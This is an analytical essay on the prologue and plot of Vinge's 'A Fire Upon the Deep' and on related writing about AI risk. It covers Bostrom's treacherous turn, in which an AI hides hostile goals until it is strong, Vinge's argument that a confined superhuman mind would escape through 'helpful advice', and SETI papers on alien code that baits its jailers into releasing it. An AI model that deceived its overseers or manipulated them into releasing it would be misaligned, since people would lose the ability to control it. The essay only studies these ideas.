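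The programs that the Blight sent were less intelligent than a human when running on the frigate's primitive hardware. They shut down the software controlling the jump, but the drive had already started a mechanical process that no software could stop, and an uncontrolled jump would destroy the ship. The Blight was nearly a light-second away, so an order from it could not arrive in the less than five milliseconds that the drive had left. The Blight was trying to stop the ship, and the explosion frustrated it because the cargo might have made it stronger as well as killed it. Some accounts leave this out and simply say that the Blight destroyed the frigate.

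On 6 April 1991, Vinge noted that some readers might find this break-in inconsistent with the Blight's fleet later being unable to take over the Out of Band II, the ship that carries Ravna to the Tines' planet. Two months later he decided to leave it as it was. The backdoor explains the difference well enough, since the Blight had planted it while the frigate was at the lab and never had possession of the Out of Band II.

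The distances are harder to defend. To travel almost a light-second from a standing start in one minute, the frigate would need to accelerate at about 17,000 times Earth's gravity. Over a whole hour, it would need nearly five times Earth's gravity, but the prologue seems to have the ships lifting off only seconds or minutes before the explosion. Antigravity might explain this, but it is more likely that Vinge cared about the suspense and didn't recheck the sums, as he admits about the notes.

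### What the Blight let go

The Blight scarcely noticed when the container ship jumped away, two hundred thousand kilometres from the explosion. A few humans had escaped, and "the universe was welcome to them". It believed the dangerous thing had died with the frigate. It found and removed the blind spots, destroyed every copy of the poison it could find, and decided it had no enemies left.

But Countermeasure was on the container ship. In chapter 1, gray mold covers the walls around the sleeping children, and something like gray fungus grows out of the clean ceramic of the hull near the pilots' seats. Johanna's parents keep Jefri away from it. A first-time reader could easily think the Blight had infected the ship, since its flowering made mold curl out of the lab's walls. Vinge was aware of the resemblance, and he cut some lines about the Blight from the end of the prologue. They asked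 what emotion a fungus needs, which clashed with how he described Countermeasure's appearance.

Vinge never says what was in the frigate's container. It could have been a copy of Countermeasure or some other piece of the archive that served as a decoy, or the record itself could have been false. The matt.sh essay interprets the frigate as a decoy that the plotters sacrificed. That reading fits the ghosts' "deception" and a note in which Vinge supposes that the Blight later realised, off stage, that it "had been gulled". It also explains why the Blight stopped worrying. Without the record, it would still have wondered what was missing from the archive, but the record led it to believe that the missing item was on the frigate, which it watched burn. If this was the plan, the Olsndots don't seem to have known, because they were expecting to meet the frigate.

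In a note of 9 January 1991, Vinge writes that the Blight must not learn at this point in the story that Countermeasure has escaped, so that it will be less prepared in the Low Beyond. If it had known, it would have sent forces there at once, and the rescue that fills most of the novel could hardly have taken place.

Keeping this secret was easier because the last part of the prologue follows the Blight's own view of events, so the reader is misled along with it. Vinge didn't like having to do this, and wrote, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV [point of view] -- too bad!" He gives no reason, but the opening lines of the prologue, in which "even the omniscient viewpoint quails", suggest that he thought such a mind was beyond description. When the Blight reacts to the explosion, the narrator says "Try emotions" and then offers elation, horror and frustration as rough translations of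 something more, and less, than a human might feel. The reader also learns the Blight's intentions, which nobody at the High Lab knew, because the researchers could judge it only by how their machines behaved.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the same problem, that good behaviour is weak evidence of what a system will do once it is stronger, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His scenario begins with self-driving vehicles and military robots. They have accidents, engineers make them smarter, and the accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then use a sandbox (an isolated test environment) to test a much more general AI that can improve itself. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out.

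By then the old lesson no longer holds. Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and he calls this change a treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and more so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and starts to remake the world according to its own values. In the full text of the book, Bostrom adds that it forms a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival.

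Bostrom warns against imagining this too narrowly. An AI that doesn't care about its own survival might malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers, so that they put more trust in a successor with similar goals. Or an AI might be sincerely helpful at first. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it will do good work until it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more effective. It might then hide the idea until nobody could stop it.

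Much of this also happens at the High Lab. The archive is friendly, the recipes work, and the early machines are apparently well behaved, so each success encourages the researchers to build more. The Blight hides what it is until it is safe to reveal itself, and it looks forward to a dominion without enemies, which is more or less a singleton. The advice to stop resupply also resembles Bostrom's reassuring malfunction, since both give the engineers a reason to trust what comes next.

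However, the Blight did not exist for nearly the whole year, and came into being only days before the end. The earlier machines behaved well because somebody had written the recipes that way, not because they were hiding a plan. In Bostrom's story, the AI that will later strike is already in the sandbox, so a good enough test might expose it. At the High Lab, even a perfect test for hidden motives would probably have found nothing for months, because the machines didn't have any yet.

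The danger also comes from a different source. The Blight was hostile from the start and had ruled before. It intends to regain "the dominion of five billion years before", and to keep it this time. The researchers didn't choose its goals, so they couldn't have made it safe by choosing better ones. Bostrom's AI can be dangerous without being hostile. In the sponsor example, its makers give it a goal that sounds harmless, and the danger comes from how literally it pursues that goal. Finding the Blight far-fetched is therefore not a reason to reject Bostrom's argument.

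Some of the staff had suspected the Blight for days before it struck, and it struck early because it had found the inventory record. Nobody let it out of a sandbox or had to decide whether it was safe to release, because by the time anyone was worried, it already controlled the lab's equipment.

Bostrom's story also has nothing like Countermeasure. The people on the container ship escaped with Countermeasure because someone had tampered with the Blight before it woke, leaving it with blind spots. Without those blind spots, the Blight would surely have found the ghosts, and probably the container too. So the escape is poor evidence that human researchers could outwit a superintelligence that was hiding from them.

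The prologue appeared 22 years before *Superintelligence*. On page 3 of the book, Bostrom credits "Vernor Vinge's seminal essay" of 1993 with starting to popularise the idea of a technological singularity. The excerpt on the treacherous turn doesn't mention Vinge, and its examples come from transport and military robots. Bostrom may have read the novel, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A mind that expects to be stronger later has an obvious reason to behave well until then, and two writers could easily have noticed this separately.

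## How the Blight spread from one laboratory across the Beyond

After it flowered, the Blight spread from the High Lab. Over roughly the next fourteen months it took over a growing part of the High Beyond, killed at least three Powers and chased the refugees' cargo towards the bottom of the Beyond. Its methods became more ordinary the lower it went. Near the Transcend, it could take over a site by sending it a message. In the Middle Beyond it needed sabotage and thousands of warships, and at the bottom it could only send a fleet in pursuit.

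### How long the conquest took

Vinge's story calendar has one fixed date, 23 June 15988, which he says he chose more or less arbitrarily. The other dates below are estimated from intervals in the story and his notes.

| Approximate date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 15988 | The Blight flowers and the container ship escapes. | Vinge's starting date |
| Late July 15988 at the earliest | Ravna learns about the refugees from Blueshell and Greenstalk. | A note puts this 36 days after Straum left the Net, presumably after the flowering. |
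| December 15988 | The Blight destroys Relay and kills Old One. | The Out of Band II has travelled for six months when the final chase begins. |
| June 15989 | Sjandra Kei dies, and the Blight sends a fleet after the Out of Band II. | A message on the Net puts the Blight's start "a year ago". |
| August 15989 | The ship reaches the Tines' planet, and Pham sets off Countermeasure. | The chase lasts about eight weeks. |

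The message is *The Blight's goal at the Bottom*, which its sender dates 8.15 days after the fall of Sjandra Kei. "A year" is a round figure, so the last three dates could be off by weeks. Vinge also marked the word "months" in the passage about the voyage for checking. *A Fire upon the Deep by Vernor Vinge* (Minne, 2019) places the story in Org years 52089 to 52091, apparently the Vrinimi Organization's count. A fourteen-month story can span parts of three calendar years, so these dates fit if an Org year is about as long as ours.

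### The quiet fall of Straum

Blueshell and Greenstalk left Straum about two hundred hours after it dropped off the Net. The three humanoids travelling with them insist they saw no violence. In chapter 8, Blueshell remembers that the Crypto Authority officers who had changed behaved oddly, like parts of a badly adjusted machine, as if they were "somebody's, um, fingers".

The Crypto Authority presumably looked after the codes that let Straumers tell genuine messages from forged ones. Anyone who controlled it could issue orders in other people's names, so it would have been a good place for the Blight to start before taking over the general population. The Lesser Riders, members of Blueshell's species with simpler equipment, had hardly noticed that Straum was no longer independent. One of them secretly collected messages for a news service that didn't list him, and word of the researchers'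 escape plan got out through him. The Blight probably missed him because it took the important people first.

Ravna theorizes that a hostile program could take over from inside by distorting the information on a local network. It could make the most cautious people look incompetent and invent emergencies, so that frightened staff build more advanced machines with fewer safeguards. She is guessing about the High Lab, and the prologue doesn't show any of this happening there. But the method would also work on a government, which would explain why visitors to Straum saw nothing violent.

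The traders couldn't prove that the Blight had left them alone. Their main cargo was a third of a one-time pad, random data that two parties use to encrypt messages and that is secure only while nobody else has a copy. Two other ships carried the remaining parts by different routes. The ship's records showed no break-in, but rumours about Straum travelled over the Net faster than the ship, and the customer no longer trusted the cargo.

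### Conquest by message

The Blight could also take over places without sending a ship. In a Net warning that matt.sh quotes, the sender reports that the Blight has captured a site called Arbitration Arts, which was advertising communications services. The advertisement was meant to lure customers, who would receive packets, the small units into which a network divides its messages. The Blight's packets were intelligent, and High Beyond protocols evidently let a packet do a great deal on the machine that receives it. The parts of Arbitration Arts that the Blight had taken over destroyed parts that it hadn't.

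The sender tells anyone who has received such packets in the last thousand seconds to discard them. If a computer has already processed them, the sender says to physically destroy the site and everything on its local network, even if this means destroying solar systems, and adds that in this case the reader is probably the Blight.

According to the warning, those who survive the first thirty hours or so should refuse High Beyond packets, or at least route all messages through the Middle Beyond and have them translated into a trade language and back. The warning doesn't include a reason. Presumably machines in the Middle Beyond are too limited to run an intelligent packet, and translation keeps the meaning of a message but loses anything hidden in its exact form. Similarly, someone who distrusts a computer file can read it aloud to a colleague, who retypes it. Translation wouldn't help if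 the meaning itself was dangerous, as it was with the recipes in the archive.

By the time of the Sandor message, the Blight had tried to break into virtually every node at the top of the Beyond. As a defence, the network there ran on protocols hardly better than those lower down, so the High Beyond was losing one of its main advantages.

Nobody outside knew what was left of the people the Blight had conquered. One speculation in the novel (also on matt.sh) is that no self-aware minds remained among them, "only billions of teleoperated devices".

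### The lull and the attack on Relay

Most observers had taken the Blight for a Class Two perversion, a kind of malevolent Power that the Net recorded about once a century and that normally lasted about ten years. For a while the evidence fitted. In chapter 16, the Blight's growth slows, refugees stop arriving and the panic on the Net dies down. Blueshell jokes that the Blight is settling into middle age. Old One had thought it too pitiful to kill another Power "in a billion years".

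On 8 June 1991 Vinge wrote that he didn't know why the Blight's growth had slowed, unless it had to do with planning the attack on Old One. Someone with the initials "jdv", presumably the novelist Joan D. Vinge, his former wife, had suggested telling readers that the lull was false. Frenkel proposed a few cautionary words about how a blight's growth can change. The chapter includes neither, so a first-time reader has no more warning than the characters.

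Relay lay in the Middle Beyond, where the Blight could not use its most advanced weapons. Instead, over several weeks, the Blight drifted a few grams of self-copying machines into Relay. These wrecked the High Beyond equipment on which Relay depended, just as a fleet of almost four thousand ships arrived. Ravna's boss, Grondr, told her that Relay would have been stronger than the fleet if it hadn't been "rotting from the inside". Its Docks, a platform a thousand kilometres long, hung over a planet on antigravity fabric instead of orbiting it, so they fell when the fabric failed.

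Meanwhile the Blight was killing Old One, thousands of light-years away in the Transcend. Speaking through Pham, Old One called the attack on Relay a diversion and said the Blight was something very old and very big, not a Class Two perversion. Old One had seized most of Relay's transmitters during the fight. Vrinimi's staff didn't believe the explanation and were trying to force Old One off the transmitters when their own defences collapsed. In its last moments, Old One called the Out of Band II down to Ravna and put what help it could into Pham.

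When Relay fell, the Beyond lost a site that carried two per cent of Net traffic and was one of the most useful for following events in many places. According to chapter 7, Relay had a clear line of sight to thirty per cent of the Beyond, including many systems at the very bottom.

### A species with a back door

At the end of the prologue, the Blight thought its old enemy had burned with the frigate. But *The Blight's goal at the Bottom*, a message from the military corporation Sandor Arbitration Intelligence, reports that the Blight had been searching for something almost from the beginning. It stole whole archives and sent very large fleets through the top of the Beyond and the Low Transcend to look for others that were off the Net. Either it soon discovered its mistake, or it was still looking for the piece missing from its recipes.

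The Blight had been searching the High Beyond, which was far too high. The Out of Band II was on its way down when it stopped at a settlement called Harmonious Repose, where the Blight took over Greenstalk. The search of the High Beyond ended about two thousand seconds before the ship got away. Less than six hours later, Sandor saw the start of a fleet that sent no messages to the Net.

Greenstalk was vulnerable because she was a Skroderider. Skroderiders are plantlike beings with almost no short-term memory, and each rides a wheeled cart, a skrode, that provides that memory. The skrode's design is more than a billion years old, and the Blight could use the skrode to control the Rider. In chapter 33, Pham argues that the Blight must have shaped the Riders' biology as well, since the takeover was so smooth. If he is right, the Blight had prepared them during its earlier dominion. Riders had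 since become popular traders across much of the Middle Beyond, without knowing that the Blight could control them.

At first this makes Blueshell and Greenstalk look like spies, since they had come to Relay from Straum, but Pham realizes that if the Blight had controlled either of them then, it would have known about the Tines' planet from the start. Riders had always been easy to take over, but nobody controlled these two for most of the novel. In an unused passage in Vinge's notes, Pham blames them for the fall of Relay, and Ravna doubts that two outsiders could have caused it.

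Fear of a takeover also did damage. The silent fleet sent the ship about thirty messages in the format used for maintaining skrodes. Pham had the ship reject them unread, but Riders had designed the ship, so he couldn't be certain it obeyed. He locked Blueshell out of the controls, rewrote the security software and set up armed checkpoints. Three weeks later his changes helped set off a chain of failures in which a fire destroyed most of the workshop and the ship lost half its water to space. In a note, Vinge wondered whether readers in 1992 would believe in failures like these, and guessed that they might be everyday news after 1996 or so.

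### Sandor's explanation

Sandor collects its news along routes that share no intermediate sites, so no one along the way can tamper with all of it. Sandor worries most about the Blight's stability. Other Powers change and lose interest in the Beyond, but Sandor sees no sign that the Blight is changing, and fears it could rule the High Beyond permanently. Yet if that were possible, it should already have happened in the billions of years of recorded history. Sandor guesses that the Blight did appear once before, and that it has a natural enemy that stopped it.

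Sandor compares what followed to a familiar problem in network security. Defenders can remove a hostile program from every computer they know about, but on a wide network they can never be sure they have found every copy. In this case the missed copy was in an archive that was off the Net, or later dropped off it. The Straumers started both that copy and a copy of the defence stored beside it, which had found nothing there to act on.

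This also answers a complaint on matt.sh that Vinge never explains why the disease and the cure were in the same place. Sandor admits it is speculating, but Pham confirms the central point near the end of the novel, when he learns that Countermeasure killed the Blight long ago. Sandor wrongly supposes that the defence program retreated to the depths by itself, but the refugees carried it there. It also doesn't know about the blind spots in the Blight.

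The researchers thought the archive was safe partly because it was isolated, so it couldn't infect anyone over a network. The clean-up failed because that isolation also kept anyone from reaching the archive to clean it.

### The chase to the bottom

A starship in the Beyond moves by making many tiny jumps each second, and its computers must calculate every one. Computers work more slowly lower in the Beyond, so ships travel more slowly there. The Out of Band II left Relay at almost fifty light-years an hour. At the bottom of the Beyond, where ships make one light-year a day, it would have been about 1,200 times slower.

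The same limits applied to the Blight's fleet, which it had hastily assembled from the nearest ships. Sandor expected them to perform worse as they descended but still thought them stronger than anything else that could get there in time. Expensive ships suffered most. The *Ølvira*, the pride of Sjandra Kei's security company, fell five light-years behind converted freighters that had less performance to lose.

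The Blight also could not bring its full intelligence along, for the same reason its agents aboard the frigate had been limited. It was still dangerous, but its quarry could hope to outrun it. Sandor suggested watching what the fleet did on arrival. If it destroyed the place at once, something there was a danger to the Blight. Otherwise, the Blight might want something there that would make it stronger. Countermeasure took effect before anyone could find out.

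### Sjandra Kei and the price of the ending

The Blight's first victims were the people who had built it, at the High Lab and then throughout Straumli Realm. The next humans to suffer were the people of Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home and the largest human civilisation in the Beyond, who had done nothing to cause it. Some posters on the Net claimed that the Blight spread through humans and might have created them for that purpose. A group calling itself the Alliance for the Defense believed this and attacked Sjandra Kei.

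Sjandra Kei had expected trouble and paid its security company an enormous premium. When the Alliance's ships appeared, the company's fleet went out to meet them, but bombs that the Alliance must have launched weeks earlier were already heading for the inner worlds. They killed billions of people, including nearly all the Dirokimes, a non-human species living there. The Alliance boasted about the attack on the Net. It believed that humans were tools of the Blight, which was roughly true of the Skroderiders, a species it was not targeting.

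Pham tells the surviving fleet that the Alliance destroyed their home but that the Blight created the situation that made this possible. He has a point, although nothing in the chapter suggests that the Blight ordered the attack. He reaches them using the cargo that nobody would buy, a third of a one-time pad, which is enough to keep a conversation private. The survivors want revenge on the Alliance, but many also die delaying the Blight's ships.

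Countermeasure then ended the threat but did far more harm. It first pulled the boundary of the Slow Zone inward, which briefly let the Blight's fleet race towards the Tines' planet at thirty light-years an hour. Then the boundary surged outward, high enough, as far as Pham could tell, to trap the Blight where it was. The essay on matt.sh puts the toll at over a million solar systems, with tens of thousands of worlds dying at once when their automation failed. Minne goes further and writes that the surge eliminated every Beyonder civilisation in its path, but people can live in the Slow Zone, and many worlds probably survived, though without starships, the Net or the machines they had relied on. Even so, trillions died, and nearly all of them had no connection to the archive.

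## Containment and alien code: the arguments from 1993 to 2022

A year after the novel came out, Vinge argued that isolating a superhuman mind wouldn't work on Earth either. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium that March, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He then asked whether anyone could control such a mind.

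### The prisoner who thinks faster

Vinge was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for promoting nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. Drexler accepted that superhuman minds were coming and that they would be a threat. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he argued that people could physically confine them, or build rules into them, and then examine and safely use their results.

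Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". In his example, you are shut in your house with only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that, over years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

At that ratio, one week for the jailers is a million weeks for the prisoner, or about 19,000 years. Five years of planning inside the house would take less than three minutes outside. A jailer who needs one minute to read a message and type a reply gives the prisoner almost two years to prepare the next message. In a week of nonstop conversation, they would exchange about 10,000 messages.

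Vinge doesn't explain why the jailers would act on the advice. Presumably they built the prisoner to be useful, and it is only useful if they act on what it tells them. Drexler answers that they should examine the advice first, so the disagreement depends on whether checking an idea is much easier than having it. It often is, as when a mathematician can check a proof in an afternoon after someone else took years to find it. But if the advice is a design for an unfamiliar machine, the jailers may have to build the machine to find out what it does. Blueshell makes the same point in the novel about recipes from the Transcend.

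Thinking faster doesn't give the prisoner more facts, which arrive at the jailers' pace. Vinge didn't think speed was the most important difference. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and expected it to burn out after a few weeks of outside time. He suggested that running a dog's mind for a thousand years might never produce a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, though he found it hard to describe. His prisoner is the weak kind, so if the example works, a stronger mind should escape more easily.

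Vinge was no more hopeful about built-in rules. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. The prologue has little parallel to this argument because the High Lab had no competitors.

The High Lab partly illustrates the confinement argument. Its remote site and missing Net link were a kind of confinement, and the advice in the archive to do without supply ships seemed helpful but served the Blight. But Vinge's prisoner studies its jailers before advising them, while at the High Lab the advice came before there was a prisoner. No program was running in the archive, so it couldn't adapt to its readers, and whoever wrote the recipes had finished about five billion years earlier. The writer had plenty of time to think, as Vinge's fast prisoner does, but couldn't correct a mistake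 once the readers arrived.

One passage in the essay does closely match the awakening. Vinge writes that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers involved, and imagines them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". The High Lab's network transcends in much the same way, during one more round of modifications.

Vinge doesn't mention the novel in the essay, although his thirty annotated sources include *Dune*, Greg Bear's *Blood Music* and two of his own stories. The essay shows that he believed confinement would fail, and it is reasonable to read the prologue with that in mind, but he never offered the High Lab as an example. According to *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), he invented the Zones of Thought because his best guesses about the future led to a world that would defy description. Because of the Zones, the essay's conclusion doesn't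 apply to most of the novel's galaxy, whereas Earth, as the essay describes it, has no region where a machine can't outthink the people guarding it.

### Designs from the sky

The archive resembles a message more than a prisoner, and other writers had already imagined a dangerous message. In *A for Andromeda*, a seven-part BBC television serial written in 1961 by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot, scientists pick up a radio signal from another galaxy that contains the design of an advanced computer. They build it, and it gives them instructions for making a living organism, a young woman they name Andromeda. She and the computer develop technology for the military, whose interest in it outweighs early suspicions. One scientist, John Fleming, decides the aim is to subjugate humanity. The characters destroy the computer, and Andromeda dies.

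Here, too, people follow instructions of unknown origin step by step, and they continue because each result is useful. But Hoyle's humans can still smash the machine. The instructions survive because, in the 1962 sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, a company has built a duplicate.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar idea in his non-fiction book *Mind Children* (1988). Turchin's *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search* recounts that Moravec imagined people downloading an intelligent program from space. The program promises its host new opportunities, copies itself by the million, destroys the host, and uses the planet's resources to send copies to other worlds. SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, mostly by listening for radio signals. Vinge's essay cites *Mind Children*, though only for its estimates of computer power. Vinge began the novel the year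 Moravec's book came out, so he may have known this passage while he was writing, but nothing in the essay shows that he did.

Robert Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab in the United States, first suggested that a signal might directly infect the millions of home computers on which volunteers were processing SETI signals. Programmers replied that computers keep data apart from programs, and that nobody could write a virus for a machine without knowing how it worked. In a second paper, in 2006, Carrigan added that a signal might contain bait to tempt people to build something dangerous themselves. He argued that sending a lot of information takes few resources, and that a message could easily be too large for anyone to see its purpose. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), a blog post on that paper, thought a Trojan horse made far more sense than a virus, since the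 message could describe the computer along with the program.

Brad Templeton asked in a blog post whether anyone should run such a program. He knew Vinge's novel well because his company, ClariNet, had published the annotated edition. ClariNet's newsgroup announcement of the collection, *Available via FTP, online or on CD-ROM*, mentions that AI is central to the book.

Templeton had set out the argument briefly by March 2005 in *Can we run an Alien AI?* Suppose a signal describes a computer architecture, followed by a long program that nobody can decipher. People would be very tempted to run it. But if the program holds the knowledge they want from it, it is probably smarter than they are, and its goals would be alien. Templeton borrows a claim from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that people can't keep a much smarter mind locked in a box because it will talk them into letting it out.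 An AI that wanted to grow might therefore broadcast itself at the speed of light and wait for someone to run it. It could then use its hosts' resources to build more computers and transmitters, whether or not it also helped them.

Templeton gives no probability. He compares the situation to Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which people argue about whether to build a transporter from alien plans and then build it. He expects the argument over an AI to be longer and probably to end in a refusal. He doesn't mention *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which had been published thirteen years earlier. A commenter pointed out that Hoyle had already used the idea, called Hoyle's fiction very bad, and wondered what "a real author" would do with it.

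### Turchin's estimate

Alexey Turchin, a Moscow-based writer on threats to human survival, made the argument at greatest length, in three versions of one paper. He calls the scenario a "SETI-attack". An obviously artificial beacon draws astronomers to a weaker signal nearby that carries more data. That signal starts with pictures, which any species with eyes and radio could probably decode. The pictures teach symbols for electronic parts, and the message then uses these symbols to describe the circuit of a very simple computer. The rest of the message is a program for that computer.

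People wouldn't have to build the computer, since they could imitate it in software on a modern one. They would need a reason to run the program, and Turchin lists several kinds of bait. The sender might offer to cure diseases, promise power over rivals, or warn of an enemy and invite humanity into an alliance. Once loose, the AI would turn the solar system into another transmitter.

He estimated the risk that this would wipe out humanity in the twenty-first century by multiplying six probabilities.

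| Condition | Probability | Turchin's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Other civilisations exist close enough to send a long message | 10% | He thinks humanity is probably alone in the observable universe. |
| A self-improving AI can fit into a message | 90% | The starting program might be only hundreds of kilobytes long. |
| A civilisation able to make such an attack exists where its signals could have reached Earth | 50% | This depends on how common civilisations are and how many victims pass the message on. |
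| People find the signal while they are still vulnerable | 50% | He expected a window of about twenty years, until humanity has an AI that can enforce a ban. |
| Somebody runs the program and loses control of it | 90% | Many people would have copies. |
| Everyone dies | 80% | The strongest possible transmitter would use up the whole solar system. |

The product is 1.62 per cent, which Turchin rounds to about 1 per cent and calls accurate to within a factor of ten. The first figure, 10 per cent, matters most and is hard to defend. Elsewhere in the post he supposes that perhaps one star in 10^30 could give rise to intelligent life, which would make 10 per cent far too high. He seems to have chosen it to allow for being wrong.

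None of the six conditions covers the main objection, which Turchin discusses separately. A commenter on the post argued that an advanced AI should already be spreading at close to the speed of light, so its probes would be the first sign of it. Turchin replied that probes might manage only 0.8 of light speed. They would then reach 0.512 of the volume that a signal reaches in the same time, so signalling would cover about twice as much space. Another commenter, gwern, answered that a signal affects only planets where somebody is listening during a short stage of their history, while a probe can use any star system. Gwern's point seems right. Turchin admits that such considerations "severely reduce" the likelihood of an attack, and if they cut it by a factor of ten, his estimate falls to about 0.16 per cent.

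Turchin worked on this problem in the next version, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*. He considers a sender in the Andromeda galaxy, two million light-years away, whose ships travel at half the speed of light. He gives the signal a head start of one million years over the ships, but it should be two million, because the signal needs two million years to arrive and the ships need four million. Humanity would have to become able to run the program during that interval. If the interval fell at random in Earth's history of about five billion years, the chance of this happening would be about one in 2,500.

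A sender could expect to catch someone only if new civilisations kept appearing in the target galaxy. In that case, thousands of earlier ones should be visible, but astronomers see none. Turchin concludes that most of them must have died out. Receiving such a message would therefore be evidence that civilisations like ours rarely survive.

This leads him to a case for running the program. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving alone, and the message has an even chance of saving or killing everyone. Running it would raise humanity's chance of survival fiftyfold. The arithmetic is correct, but the even chance conflicts with another of his arguments. He reckons an infected civilisation would put perhaps ten million times as much into broadcasting as a healthy one. One infected civilisation among ten million healthy ones would then send as many messages as all the rest together.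 If infected civilisations are more common than that, most messages are hostile, and a hostile sender would also promise rescue.

In the second version, Turchin still puts the risk at about 1 per cent, although he says nobody can estimate the probabilities numerically. He drops the figure in the third, *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, where he calls the necessary combination of conditions "not very probable" and the risk minor, but worth preventing because it could mean extinction. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute told Turchin that he knew of the risk and didn't consider it serious.

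Only Turchin cites Vinge's novel in this debate. The first version of his paper doesn't mention it. The second and third versions each give it one sentence, in a list of fiction that also includes *Contact* and Stanisław Lem's *His Master's Voice*. Turchin writes that the novel shows the risk of alien AI found through "space archeology", but he uses nothing from its plot.

That is understandable, because the novel doesn't fit Turchin's theory well. Ships in the Beyond fly faster than light, so a conqueror there would have much less need to send messages and wait. Turchin also expects the most common messages to be those that lead recipients to copy them most, whereas the Blight's recipe probably survived because it was off the Net, hidden from its enemies.

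### Whether anyone can make a message safe

Michael Hippke, a German astronomer, and John Learned, a physicist at the University of Hawaii, took up Carrigan's suggestion that people should decontaminate alien signals before using them. Their 2018 paper, *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, begins with a case where decontamination is possible. If a message is a simple picture or plain text, someone can print it, and any harm would then have to come from its meaning.

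A longer message would need a computer, and reading it would soon mean running it. TeX, for example, which scientists use to typeset equations, is a full programming language, so a TeX file is also a program. A sender would probably also compress a long message, and the instructions for unpacking it would be code. Nobody could carry out billions of such instructions by hand.

Carrigan had proposed quarantined computers for this. Hippke and Learned imagine a stricter version, in which a government keeps the message secret and runs it on a computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy everything. The message is presented as a friendly galactic library in the form of an AI. Running it is pointless unless someone talks to it, so the staff do. It offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 per cent more computing power. The trade seems fair, but the staff have no obvious point at which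 to stop trading. Alternatively, it tells a guard at night that it can save his dying daughter. If the secret leaks, part of the public may demand the AI's release.

They then argue that if the chance of escape in any period is above zero, the AI will get out eventually. A constant 1 per cent chance each year would add up to a 63 per cent chance within a century. But this assumes that the jailers keep the AI running and that the chance of escape doesn't shrink. Jailers who ran it for a month and then used the bombs would face a much smaller risk. In Vinge's example, though, even a month would give the prisoner more than 80,000 years to think.

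The title sounds more alarming than the paper's advice. Hippke and Learned rule out only certainty of safety, which hardly any safety measure offers. A completely risk-averse reader would have to destroy a complex message. But Hippke and Learned judge the risk very small and the potential benefit very large, without giving figures for either, and "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message.

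Their references include neither the novel nor Vinge's essay. They cite *2001: A Space Odyssey* for the idea of an alien probe buried on the Moon, but the High Lab's archive, which lies under the surface of a moonlike planet, would have been an equally good example. The archive's translation keys would also have been a good model for the message they invented, which offers a friendly library.

### Barnett's expanding spheres

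In 2022 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and risks to human survival, revisited whether listening for alien signals could be dangerous. He started from a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which some civilisations, called "grabby", spread quickly and visibly alter the space they occupy. In the model, no new civilisations can arise in a region once grabby ones have filled it, which explains why humans appeared so early in the universe's history.

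Such a civilisation sits at the centre of two growing spheres, an inner one that it has settled and an outer one that its first radio signals have reached. Anyone living in the shell between them could hear from it long before its ships arrived. If it expands at 90 per cent of light speed, the shell makes up about 27 per cent of the outer sphere's volume (Barnett gives 28.1 because of a subtraction error). At 99 per cent, the shell makes up only about 3 per cent. Barnett thinks that broadcasting into the shell to take over young civilisations would be worth the effort.

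He also gives the main reasons for doubting that anyone is doing this. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg at Oxford have argued that ships could get very close to the speed of light, which leaves hardly any shell. A grabby civilisation that near should be visible in the sky, and nobody has seen one. If it wanted attention, it could easily have built a beacon that astronomers would have noticed by now.

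Barnett answers the last point by suggesting that a sender might want only listeners with good computers to notice the message. If a program had arrived in 1932, when radio astronomy began, people would have had decades to study it before they had a computer that could run it. Today it would probably be on the internet within days. The High Lab's archive was selective in a similar way, since its recipes could produce a Power only for people who had brought advanced automation into the Transcend.

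Barnett is about 99 per cent confident that at least one of the objections makes the risk minimal. If all of them fail, he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that listening for signals will cause human extinction within a thousand years. His overall estimate is therefore 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which he calls highly non-robust. Spread evenly over the thousand years, this is roughly a hundredth of Turchin's figure per century. Turchin wouldn't spread the risk evenly, though, because he expects people to be vulnerable mainly until humanity has powerful AI of its own.

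Readers disagreed with Turchin much more strongly than the two estimates disagree with each other. One reader put the risk at trillionths of a percent. He doubted that aliens could write for a computer they had never seen, that a long program would survive the journey without errors, or that an ordinary computer could run a powerful AI. The first doubt is weaker if the message describes the computer its program needs. The last doubt is harder to answer, because Turchin's small program would still have to grow into something dangerous on whatever hardware its finders gave it.

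Barnett doesn't mention *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and a video script based on his draft names *A for Andromeda* as perhaps the first work to present the danger of alien code. The worry seems to come more from Hoyle than from Vinge.

### Would anyone run it?

Templeton expects that people would leave a dangerous alien program alone if one arrived, and one of Barnett's readers asked who would be dumb enough to run alien code without first translating it into something people could understand. Turchin agrees that most people would refuse, but argues that if tens of thousands have a copy, one of them will run it out of curiosity, and governments may run it for fear that a rival already has. Another of Barnett's readers thought someone would almost certainly run known alien source code if it were posted online.

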